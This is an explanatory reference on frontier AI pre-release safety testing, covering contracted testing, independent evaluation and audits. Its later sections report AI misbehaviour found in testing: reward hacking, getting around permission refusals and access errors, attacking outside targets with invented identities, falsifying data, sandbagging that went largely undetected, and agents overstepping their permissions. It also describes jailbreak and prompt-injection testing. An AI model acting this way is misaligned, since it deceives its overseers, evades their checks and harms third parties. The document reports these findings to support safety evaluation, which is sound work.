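# Pre-release safety checks on AI models and whether outside contractors can run them

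## What pre-release checks are and who may carry them out

A pre-release check is a test or review that an AI developer completes before making a model available to users. Some checks measure what the model can do, some record how it behaves, and some test whether its protections can be bypassed. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to release the model, hold it back for more work, or release it with restrictions, such as limiting access to a small group of approved customers.

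Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, make that decision largely by rules they wrote themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the industry body's member AI developers, describes a typical two-stage process. Staff first test whether the model crosses a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protections. One example is substantial help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum offers no general standard for acceptable risk, which depends on how the developer plans to deploy the model and on the wider risk landscape.

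The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. If it hires an outside firm to run the tests, it still sets the thresholds and makes the final decision.

### The terms of a test

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Outside testers often receive a checkpoint before the final version exists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. However, an early checkpoint may differ from the model that users eventually get.

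To do much on a test, a model needs a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which it carries out a task. OpenAI gives an example in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Its model GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks built for hacking tests when the harness included "compaction", a method of preserving the relevant parts of a long task as the record of it grows.

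*Elicitation* means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. Much of it is choosing a good harness and allowing a large enough budget. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so even the best score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, uses the word a little more broadly. It includes drawing out whatever level of performance the question calls for, such as how the model performs in ordinary use. The guide also warns evaluators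 against going too far and tuning their setup so closely to the test that the score misleads.

*Safeguards* are the filters, monitors and refusals meant to stop people from misusing a model. For example, a classifier might block requests for help with hacking. Safeguards make a model's ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Testers therefore sometimes switch the filters off or use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave such a version to a panel of biology experts so they could see how much help the underlying model would provide.

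A *transcript* is the full record of what a model wrote and did during one test run, including its tool use and the responses it received. Reading transcripts can change a result substantially. One such result is a model's *time horizon*, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were removed.

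The developer reports its tests in a *system card* at release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes the exercise with the biology experts. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for better reporting, notes that system cards document a system's characteristics and capabilities, and argues that readers also need a record of how an outside examination was done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often leave out how they worked. Readers may therefore learn that outsiders tested the model without learning what kind of evidence the tests provide.

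### Three arrangements that look alike

An outside organisation can stand in at least three different relations to the developer.

In *contracted testing*, an outside body does the developer's own testing to the developer's specification. A developer might write a set of hacking tasks, fix the budget and the scoring, and pay a security firm to run them and return the transcripts. In an *independent evaluation*, the outside body chooses its own methods and states its own conclusion. METR's time-horizon estimates are an example, since METR applies its own tasks and scoring to models from many developers. An *audit* is an outside check of whether a developer's claims and practices are true and meet a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as combining evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, with verification, which checks whether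 a particular claim is true, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training. Their version of an audit also requires deep access to information that the company does not publish.

In their pure forms the arrangements compare as follows.

| | Contracted testing | Independent evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method | The developer | The evaluator | The auditor, working from a standard or from the developer's claims |
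| Who owns the result | The developer | The evaluator owns the conclusion; a contract may give the developer rights over the underlying material | The auditor owns the opinion; the company's records remain its own |
| Who may publish | The developer | The evaluator, often only after the developer's review | The auditor or the company, usually in summary, with the full report going to the board and sometimes a regulator |
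| What it is evidence of | How the model performed on the developer's chosen test | How the model performed on a test the developer did not choose | Whether the developer's claims hold and its practices meet the standard |

The last row matters most to anyone relying on the result. Even if a contractor runs a test flawlessly, a bad design will still affect the result. An independent evaluation of a model's hacking ability, however good, doesn't show that the developer followed its own release procedure. An auditor could establish that a company broke its own rules without running any new tests on the model.

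Audits in this sense are also rare. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. However, they counted METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of its models committing sabotage among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. So when a company says outsiders "audited" its model, it is worth checking whether they examined the company's claims or only ran tests.

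Real contracts do not fit neatly into the rows on ownership and publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, whom the agreements call suppliers. One excerpt treats the supplier's work product, and anything an unreleased model produces, as OpenAI's confidential information. The supplier may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published work after such a review. But the excerpt does not limit OpenAI's approval right to those two grounds. Another, looser excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial findings from the publicly released version of a model, and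 ends most confidentiality duties after two years.

An evaluator can therefore be free to choose its method and reach its own conclusion, but not to tell anyone what it found before release. This is a serious restriction when the public needs the finding in time to affect the release. The restriction does not make the published evaluations especially suspect.

### Which of these is outsourcing?

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work by three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These categories help show where contracted testing fits.

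Confirmation means examining the developer's existing work. The assessor might re-run selected tests, which is most useful when a model has scored just below a threshold. It might carry out a *methodology review*, which examines how the developer tested and what it concluded, without repeating the tests. For instance, a reviewer could ask whether a *capture-the-flag test*, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network, measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Or the assessor might review the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to release, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Re-running a test can expose a coding mistake that a methodology review would miss, but it will not reveal that the test measures the wrong thing.

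Robustness means examining the same safety question with a different method. The Forum includes in this category open-ended evaluations, in which outsiders choose their own techniques, and adversarial testing, in which they attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. A conclusion that two groups reach by different methods deserves more confidence than one that the second group reached by repeating the first group's work.

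Supplementation means that outsiders add to the developer's own ability to test. A company may have too few biologists to design a realistic test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or too few staff to finish all its tests during a busy period before launch. The Forum says specialist knowledge is the most common reason for this kind of help, and that the outsiders design and run evaluations for the developer's internal use. They do not judge the developer's assessment.

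Only supplementation is outsourcing in the strict sense, because the contractor carries out part of the developer's own programme of checks. If that contractor drops out, somebody else has to do those checks before the developer can apply its release rules as written. If a confirming assessor drops out, the developer loses a second opinion on work it has already done. If an evaluator using a different method drops out, the developer loses a chance to find what its own method missed.

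The same firm could fill any of these roles, so its name and reputation do not show which one it filled. An adversarial tester that chooses its own attacks and reports its own conclusion provides a test of robustness. If the developer gives it a fixed list of attacks and asks for the success rates, it is supplying labour, however skilled.

The Forum maintains that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them. It represents the developers, who have an interest in keeping control of both the tests and the decision. Still, it gives a reasonable argument, which is that internal teams know their systems and how they built them better than a visiting assessor does. That is a reason to keep knowledgeable staff involved, but it does not show that staff must run every test themselves.

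### How the lines blur in practice

OpenAI divides its outside assessments differently, into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. None of the three fits cleanly into one column of the table above.

For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of long autonomous work, deception, planning for laboratory biology and offensive hacking, in which outside teams applied their own methods. It gave them early checkpoints, selected results of its own and, for some biology and hacking tests, versions with fewer safeguards. Since then it has become more involved in the setup. In 2026 OpenAI said that it was sending evaluators specific guidance on elicitation and asking those who measure capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness. OpenAI has a good technical reason for this, since an evaluator unfamiliar with a model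 can easily underestimate it, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over a method that the evaluator supposedly chooses alone. A sensible evaluator would presumably run both the recommended setup and its own, and report the results of each.

The best example of a methodology review is the one for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. A malicious user might retrain such a model to make it more dangerous, so OpenAI did the retraining itself to estimate the worst case. It wanted to know whether the model could reach the "High" threshold for biological or hacking ability in its release rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with outside assessors, whose recommendations changed the final procedure. It recorded the recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI chose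 a review over a new evaluation because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such an experiment. The review resembled a small audit because outsiders examined the support for a claim, but OpenAI selected the claim and decided which recommendations to accept.

Expert probing is the closest of the three to contracted testing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and OpenAI included their answers in its overall assessment for release. The experts therefore chose part of the method, while OpenAI chose the question and drew the conclusion.

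Even the general labels for outside testers change. In 2025 OpenAI listed its work with the British and American government institutes separately from its third-party assessments. In August 2026 it described the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Irregular, a private company, together as "external testing partners" running third-party evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the institute decided to give the models internet access in its tests, but does not say who specified Irregular's tests. Somebody judging either set of results would do better to ask who wrote the test plan and who could have stopped publication than to rely on the label.

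Payment is a poor guide too. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

### Capacity and independence

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a developer's own evaluations tend to be insufficient. Its staff may be unable to foresee all the risks a model creates outside the company. The company also has a commercial interest in releasing the model, which can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

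A contractor can do a lot to make up for gaps in the staff's knowledge. Experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, may well understand real attacks better than the developer's own people. A contractor can do much less about the commercial pressure, because the developer still writes the specification, sets the deadline and decides what to do with the results. Even a diligent contractor won't run an awkward test that the developer has left out of the contract.

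An independent evaluator is better placed here, but it often depends on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Some evaluators do an *embedded assessment*, working inside the company with nearly the same access as its own staff. This can let them see more, but it doesn't by itself make them independent. Independent evaluators also answer the questions they consider important, which may not match the developer's thresholds. A developer whose rules include a threshold for biological weapons still needs a result on biological weapons, even if METR has carefully estimated how long the model can work on software. OpenAI accordingly treats the outside evaluations of GPT-5 as a supplement to the tests under its Preparedness Framework. The developer also keeps the release decision and any legal duties that come with it.

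A developer can contract out a check if an outside firm, working to the developer's specification, could do it as rigorously as the developer's own staff. That depends on the firm's skill, on what the developer lets it see, and on whether anyone at the developer can judge its work. Hiring a more skilful contractor does not settle whether the public should trust the result.

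## The checks a developer runs before a release, in order

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes information on every stage of the testing, from the versions that testers received to the people who approved the release. It groups the results by subject and mostly omits dates, but some checks plainly depend on others, so readers can infer a rough order. In practice the steps overlap, and staff who find a problem late have to repeat earlier work.

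OpenAI credits parts of the testing to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio (a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks) and Gray Swan (a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack).

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Who did it for Astra | What would lead to more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing versions | Checkpoints; results for earlier models | A list of versions and tests | OpenAI | The model looks clearly stronger than the last one tested in full |
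| Automated question sets | Questions, answer keys, experts' scores | Scores to compare with a threshold | OpenAI, SecureBio | A score near or above the threshold; many refusals |
| Long tasks with tools | Software or data, a harness, a budget | Success rates and transcripts | OpenAI, Irregular, SecureBio | Success on the hardest tasks, or by a shortcut |
| Expert probing | Specialists and realistic targets | Examples and a written judgement | OpenAI, SecureBio | A route to harm that the automated tests missed |
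| Trials with people | Participants with and without the model | The difference between the groups | No new trial reported; OpenAI cites earlier ones | A clear advantage for the group with the model |
| Refusals and safeguards | Harmful and harmless requests, known attacks | Rates of refusal and of successful attack | OpenAI, SecureBio, Gray Swan, four unnamed firms | An attack that works on many different requests |
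| Deception and other unwanted behaviour | Simulated work with chances to misbehave | Rates of misbehaviour | OpenAI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Serious misbehaviour, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| Repeat tests | A later version or a new product | Changes from earlier scores | OpenAI | A worse score |
| Written risk judgement | All of the above | A recommendation and a decision | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership | A gap in the evidence, or a crossed threshold |

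### Choosing which versions to test

A developer first decides how much testing a new model needs, usually by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic used to require full new tests if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), or if six months of fine-tuning and improved elicitation (ways of drawing out a model's abilities) had accumulated. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, but ran automated tests on it voluntarily.

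In its 2026 summaries, Anthropic makes the comparison in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. OpenAI took a similar shortcut with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, skipping the most demanding biology tests because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the easier ones.

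This saves a lot of work, and the reasoning seems sound for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to manage what a stronger one could not. The reasoning is less reliable for behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, but that its alignment risk, though very low, is higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

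The developer next chooses which versions of the model to give each tester. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. SecureBio measured the model's ability with the safeguard classifiers off, then used a safeguarded configuration to see what the model would refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company releases in two forms with different safeguards. One test of underlying ability can cover both forms, but the safeguards on each form need a separate test.

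Some checks now take place before the developer's own staff can use the model freely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced alignment tests that can block internal use. After these tests, it restricted Astra's deployment for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent.

### Automated question sets

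The cheapest checks are fixed sets of questions whose answers a program or another model can score. Checks for dangerous abilities mostly use exam questions. Checks for ordinary safety use conversations about subjects such as self-harm, violence and extremism, with a separate set for users under 18. OpenAI builds these conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. It runs them without its other safeguards to see how the model itself behaves.

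A developer needs something to compare an ability test score with. OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold*, often the score that a human expert at the 80th percentile would get. Crossing it suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold and calls for a closer look. Google similarly uses early-warning tests under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. These tests have alert levels meant to give notice before a model reaches the dangerous level.

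Question sets become less useful once models score far above the experts, because a further rise in score is weak evidence that the danger has grown. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its biology sets for this reason.

### Long tasks with tools

Testers measure what a model can do, as opposed to what it knows, by giving it a computer, some tools and a goal. One of OpenAI's hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. A grader checks for 16 stages of progress over five attempts, and running arbitrary code on the target earns full marks.

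Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because the flaws are old enough to appear in the training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5% of these. OpenAI seems to have counted only complete attacks in that figure, so the gap between the two scores overstates the effect of memory. The newer set is still the better evidence.

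Irregular tested Astra on its own tasks. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that required finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also solved nine of Irregular's ten longer attack scenarios at least once.

OpenAI tested Astra's AI research ability on 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High". Another test gives the model one specialised AI chip and five hours to improve an existing open model, and covers 12 combinations of model and target. A second model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives any run that cheats a score of zero.

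### Quick tests and deep dives

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI distinguishes "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests that OpenAI can run on many checkpoints and that measure something close to the dangerous ability. Deep dives are slower investigations that confirm or correct the automated results. They can include probing by experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, can ask for more.

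The hacking assessment for Astra shows why a developer would pay for both. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Tests on known flaws cannot show whether a model meets this threshold, so OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, with web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of the task). The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

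After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's security protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. An automated scorer might well have counted the first attack as a success. On the operating system, Astra found a previously unknown flaw and used it to gain higher privileges in less than 12 hours.

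Astra performed less well in Irregular's tests, with no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and no solutions to Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the choice of targets, the length of the runs or the number of subagents. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that Astra met the Critical threshold, a finding that would have been much harder to support with Irregular's results alone.

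Experts also probe a model by trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI used Astra to power dots, which are agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. Internal and external testers posed as colleagues, marketplace websites and other software agents to try to extract private data. Early testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI changed the instructions and tested selected scenarios again.

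The most direct evidence of danger comes from an *uplift trial*. Researchers give one group of people access to the model, give a comparison group only ordinary resources such as the internet, and set both the same task. If the first group does better, the model has helped. A trial in a working laboratory can reveal that people fail despite excellent written advice, which a question set cannot do, but it is slow. OpenAI cites earlier laboratory trials in its assessment of Astra and says that more trials could change its conclusion on biology, but it reports no new trial for this release.

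### Refusals and safeguards

If a model has dangerous abilities, the developer next has to find out whether users can access them. Testers send harmful requests to see which ones the model answers, and harmless ones to see which it refuses. They also try *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

OpenAI first ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against the model alone, with no filters. Astra resisted 98.2% of the attacks seeking the most severe biological help, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed the attacks to beat earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half of the test attacks from an attacking model not used in that training. It then tried attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation.

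OpenAI next attacked the whole system, including the filters. One part of its automated attacks used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the computing for the model under test. Old jailbreaks failed, but OpenAI found new ones that got the system to help build cyberattacks, and it added protections against them.

Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI judged each attack by how much forbidden material it unlocked and whether the model could still do the task well. None of the firms found an attack that met these criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who did find some, could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The firms' result is therefore better evidence that outside attackers would struggle than that the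 safeguards have no weaknesses.

Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures measure different things, but Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to a company whose attackers can keep trying.

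### Deception and other unwanted behaviour

A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. Testers look for this by giving it ordinary tasks that include a temptation or an obstacle. In one of OpenAI's tests, a separate safety model refuses permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the model encounters a warning or an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

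OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation as it was, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tool responses. This method is closer to real use than an invented scenario. When a judge had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour.

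The outside tests were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had planted a tempting target beside some very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a similar hacking test in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. In some attacks, it invented false identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this explained its actions.

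In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was short and Astra was so often suspicious.

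OpenAI told Astra to *sandbag* (deliberately do badly) on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, but nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately failed. OpenAI accepts that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it. Because Astra was following instructions, this result is not evidence that it sandbagged in the real tests, but it does make a low score on any of the earlier ability tests somewhat weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

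### Is the released model the one that was tested?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on near-final checkpoints. A former member of its technical staff thought it was bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched.

That may well have been true, but outsiders had no easy way to confirm it. The best solution is to repeat a sample of the tests, particularly those of behaviour, on the final version. A little extra training could easily change which requests a model refuses, though it probably won't give the model a new ability to design viruses.

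OpenAI created its tests of refused permissions and of warnings after Astra had finished training, so those results come from a fully trained model. It also re-ran old jailbreaks to make sure that earlier fixes still held. Apollo, however, tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version", and SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints. OpenAI does not say which ability tests it repeated on the final version or how it established that Apollo's checkpoint was representative.

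The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Dots run on Astra but have their own harness and can work for much longer. OpenAI repeated several behaviour tests in these conditions and found similar results. It then wrote a new test in which a dot handles a string of related tasks with shifting permissions. Dots overstepped their permission in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate. The tests it had run for Astra's launch were not designed to find them.

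Safeguards change as well. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Fable 5 after altering a safeguard so that certain requests about developing advanced AI go to an Opus model instead. It also removed a footnote about how models with the old safeguard behaved, because the footnote no longer applied. A model's name is not a reliable guide to the version tested either. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Anyone relying on a test result should therefore ask exactly which version, safeguards and harness were used, and what changed before release.

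### The written judgement and who signs it

OpenAI's staff collect the evidence on protections in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on the report, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for a public launch. The published card only summarizes the report, partly because the full version could help attackers.

The judgement can prompt a developer to act well before launch. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, it tightened its internal controls and paused any work with the model that did not yet comply with them.

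Anthropic has a comparable chain. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team evaluates the model's capabilities, a second team criticises the findings, and the results go to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive then "decides whatever he wants". The joke has a point, since the company has a commercial interest in a release, but the written argument at least gives others something specific to dispute. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out how the harm might occur and which models it concerns. It then supports separate claims with experience from earlier models, the incentives created by training and the findings of the pre-release tests.

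A developer can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover models that significantly help attackers, but now covers only those that can replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He argues that the new threshold is harder to reach and wrongly treats such expertise as the only obstacle that matters. He adds that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in its policy document. Readers comparing judgements from different years should check the threshold's wording before the scores.

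### Biology, from first test to final judgement

In its biology assessment of Astra, for example, OpenAI had two thresholds to apply. A model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI believes the main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, so it began with four sets of questions about experiments that go wrong.

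| Question set | Questions | Source of the human baseline | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
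| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, because Astra refused many of the questions. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model might know. Counting refusals this way moved Astra's score on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of people who have done the work, from well below the threshold to well above it. Astra ended up above the threshold on three of the four question sets. Two of those three are the sets that OpenAI thinks may be too easy for current models, which makes the evidence weaker. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High.

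It then tested for the Critical level with four biological design tasks, some of which gave the model computing tools and thousands of data points. Astra had to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, how mutations would affect a human protein, which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, and how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Three of the tasks were new and used unpublished laboratory data so that the model could not have seen the answers.

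Astra missed all four thresholds, narrowly in one case. On the virus shells it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and on the coronaviruses its best score was 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on the three new tasks. That version did slightly better on two and worse on the human protein, so refusals do not seem to explain the low scores. Undetected sandbagging still could, because removing refusals does not prevent it.

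OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tasks through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which abilities to watch for at the Critical level.

SecureBio supplied the main outside evidence. Astra got 57.8% on its virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the score, which is a third way of handling refusals and gives a figure between OpenAI's two. The helpful-only version was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reproducing biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of their original performance compared with Sol's 69%. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, it produced the first answer to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable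 in practice.

OpenAI then tested Astra's safeguards, and the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and 97.0% of less clear-cut ones. SecureBio, using different prompts, found that a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Sol had refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and allowed 99% of the harmless ones, so part of the improvement came with more refusals for legitimate users.

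OpenAI concluded that Astra is High but not Critical in biology, and needs to keep the safeguards for the High level. The High rating is easy to accept, because wrongly calling a model High causes some inconvenience and little other harm. The finding that Astra is below Critical is riskier, and it depends on four tasks that stand in for weapon design, three of them new, and on thresholds that OpenAI calls difficult to set.

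### What the documents leave out

OpenAI gives the number of questions, experts and attacks for many of its tests, but not the number of staff who ran them, the hours they worked or the cost. It reports how long Astra took to break into a browser, but not how long the experts spent supervising and checking. It reports 200,000 hours of computing time for automated attacks and gives no figure for human testers. Apollo's three days are one of the few durations stated. OpenAI doesn't name the four firms that searched for jailbreaks or say when the sequence of checks began.

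Other developers also leave gaps in their reports. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts Google's brief account of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. He complains that both companies describe tests and then withhold the results. Withholding them is sometimes justified, because detailed findings about weapons or weak safeguards could help an attacker. Publishing the staff hours spent on each check would not carry that risk. Without those figures, a developer that wants to contract out a check can't estimate a reasonable price or schedule from published reports, and would do better to time its own small trial run first.

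## Deciding which checks to hand over

Most checks contain several jobs. Someone has to design the test, run it, score it and decide what the score means for the release. A security firm may run a hacking test very well and still be the wrong body to decide whether the result crosses a threshold. It therefore makes sense to split a check into its jobs and ask these questions about each one:

1. Can the developer write the task down in full?
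2. Does verifying the result cost less than doing the work?
3. How deep must the tester's access to the model go?
4. Does the tester need secret or dangerous information?
5. Does the work depend on knowing how the developer trained the model?
6. How often must someone repeat it during development?
7. Does the skill exist outside the company, or only outside?
8. Does the developer gain from a particular answer?

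The list is this reference's own, though several of the questions overlap with published criteria described below.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how people will use the model as well as the model itself. In their example, a model that screens job applicants may need an independent evaluation, while the same model drafting emails may not. They are writing about independent evaluators, but a developer with a limited budget for contractors could use the same reasoning.

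### How the answers bear on the decision

A contractor works to a specification, so anything the developer leaves out becomes the contractor's decision. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that this is often difficult to achieve. Even a fixed set of questions can require additional safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two sets of biology questions that models could answer using a web browser. OpenAI had to block certain sites, run a classifier to spot cheating, and read every run the classifier flagged. A contractor who received only the questions and answer key might report a score that was much too high. As a simple precaution, the developer can give the written instructions to a colleague who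 did not design the test and see whether they get the same result.

Outsourcing a check saves the developer work only if verifying the result takes less work than producing it. Staff can verify a question set by re-running a random sample, and a jailbreak by trying the prompt on the model. A report that a contractor looked for jailbreaks and found none is much harder to verify, because the only full test is another search. This is a problem because release decisions usually depend on such findings.

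*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that black-box access, where the tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out, is not enough for many rigorous audits. It also notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. A developer may well be right that a check needs too much access to give to an outsider, but since the developer set that limit, it should be able to explain why.

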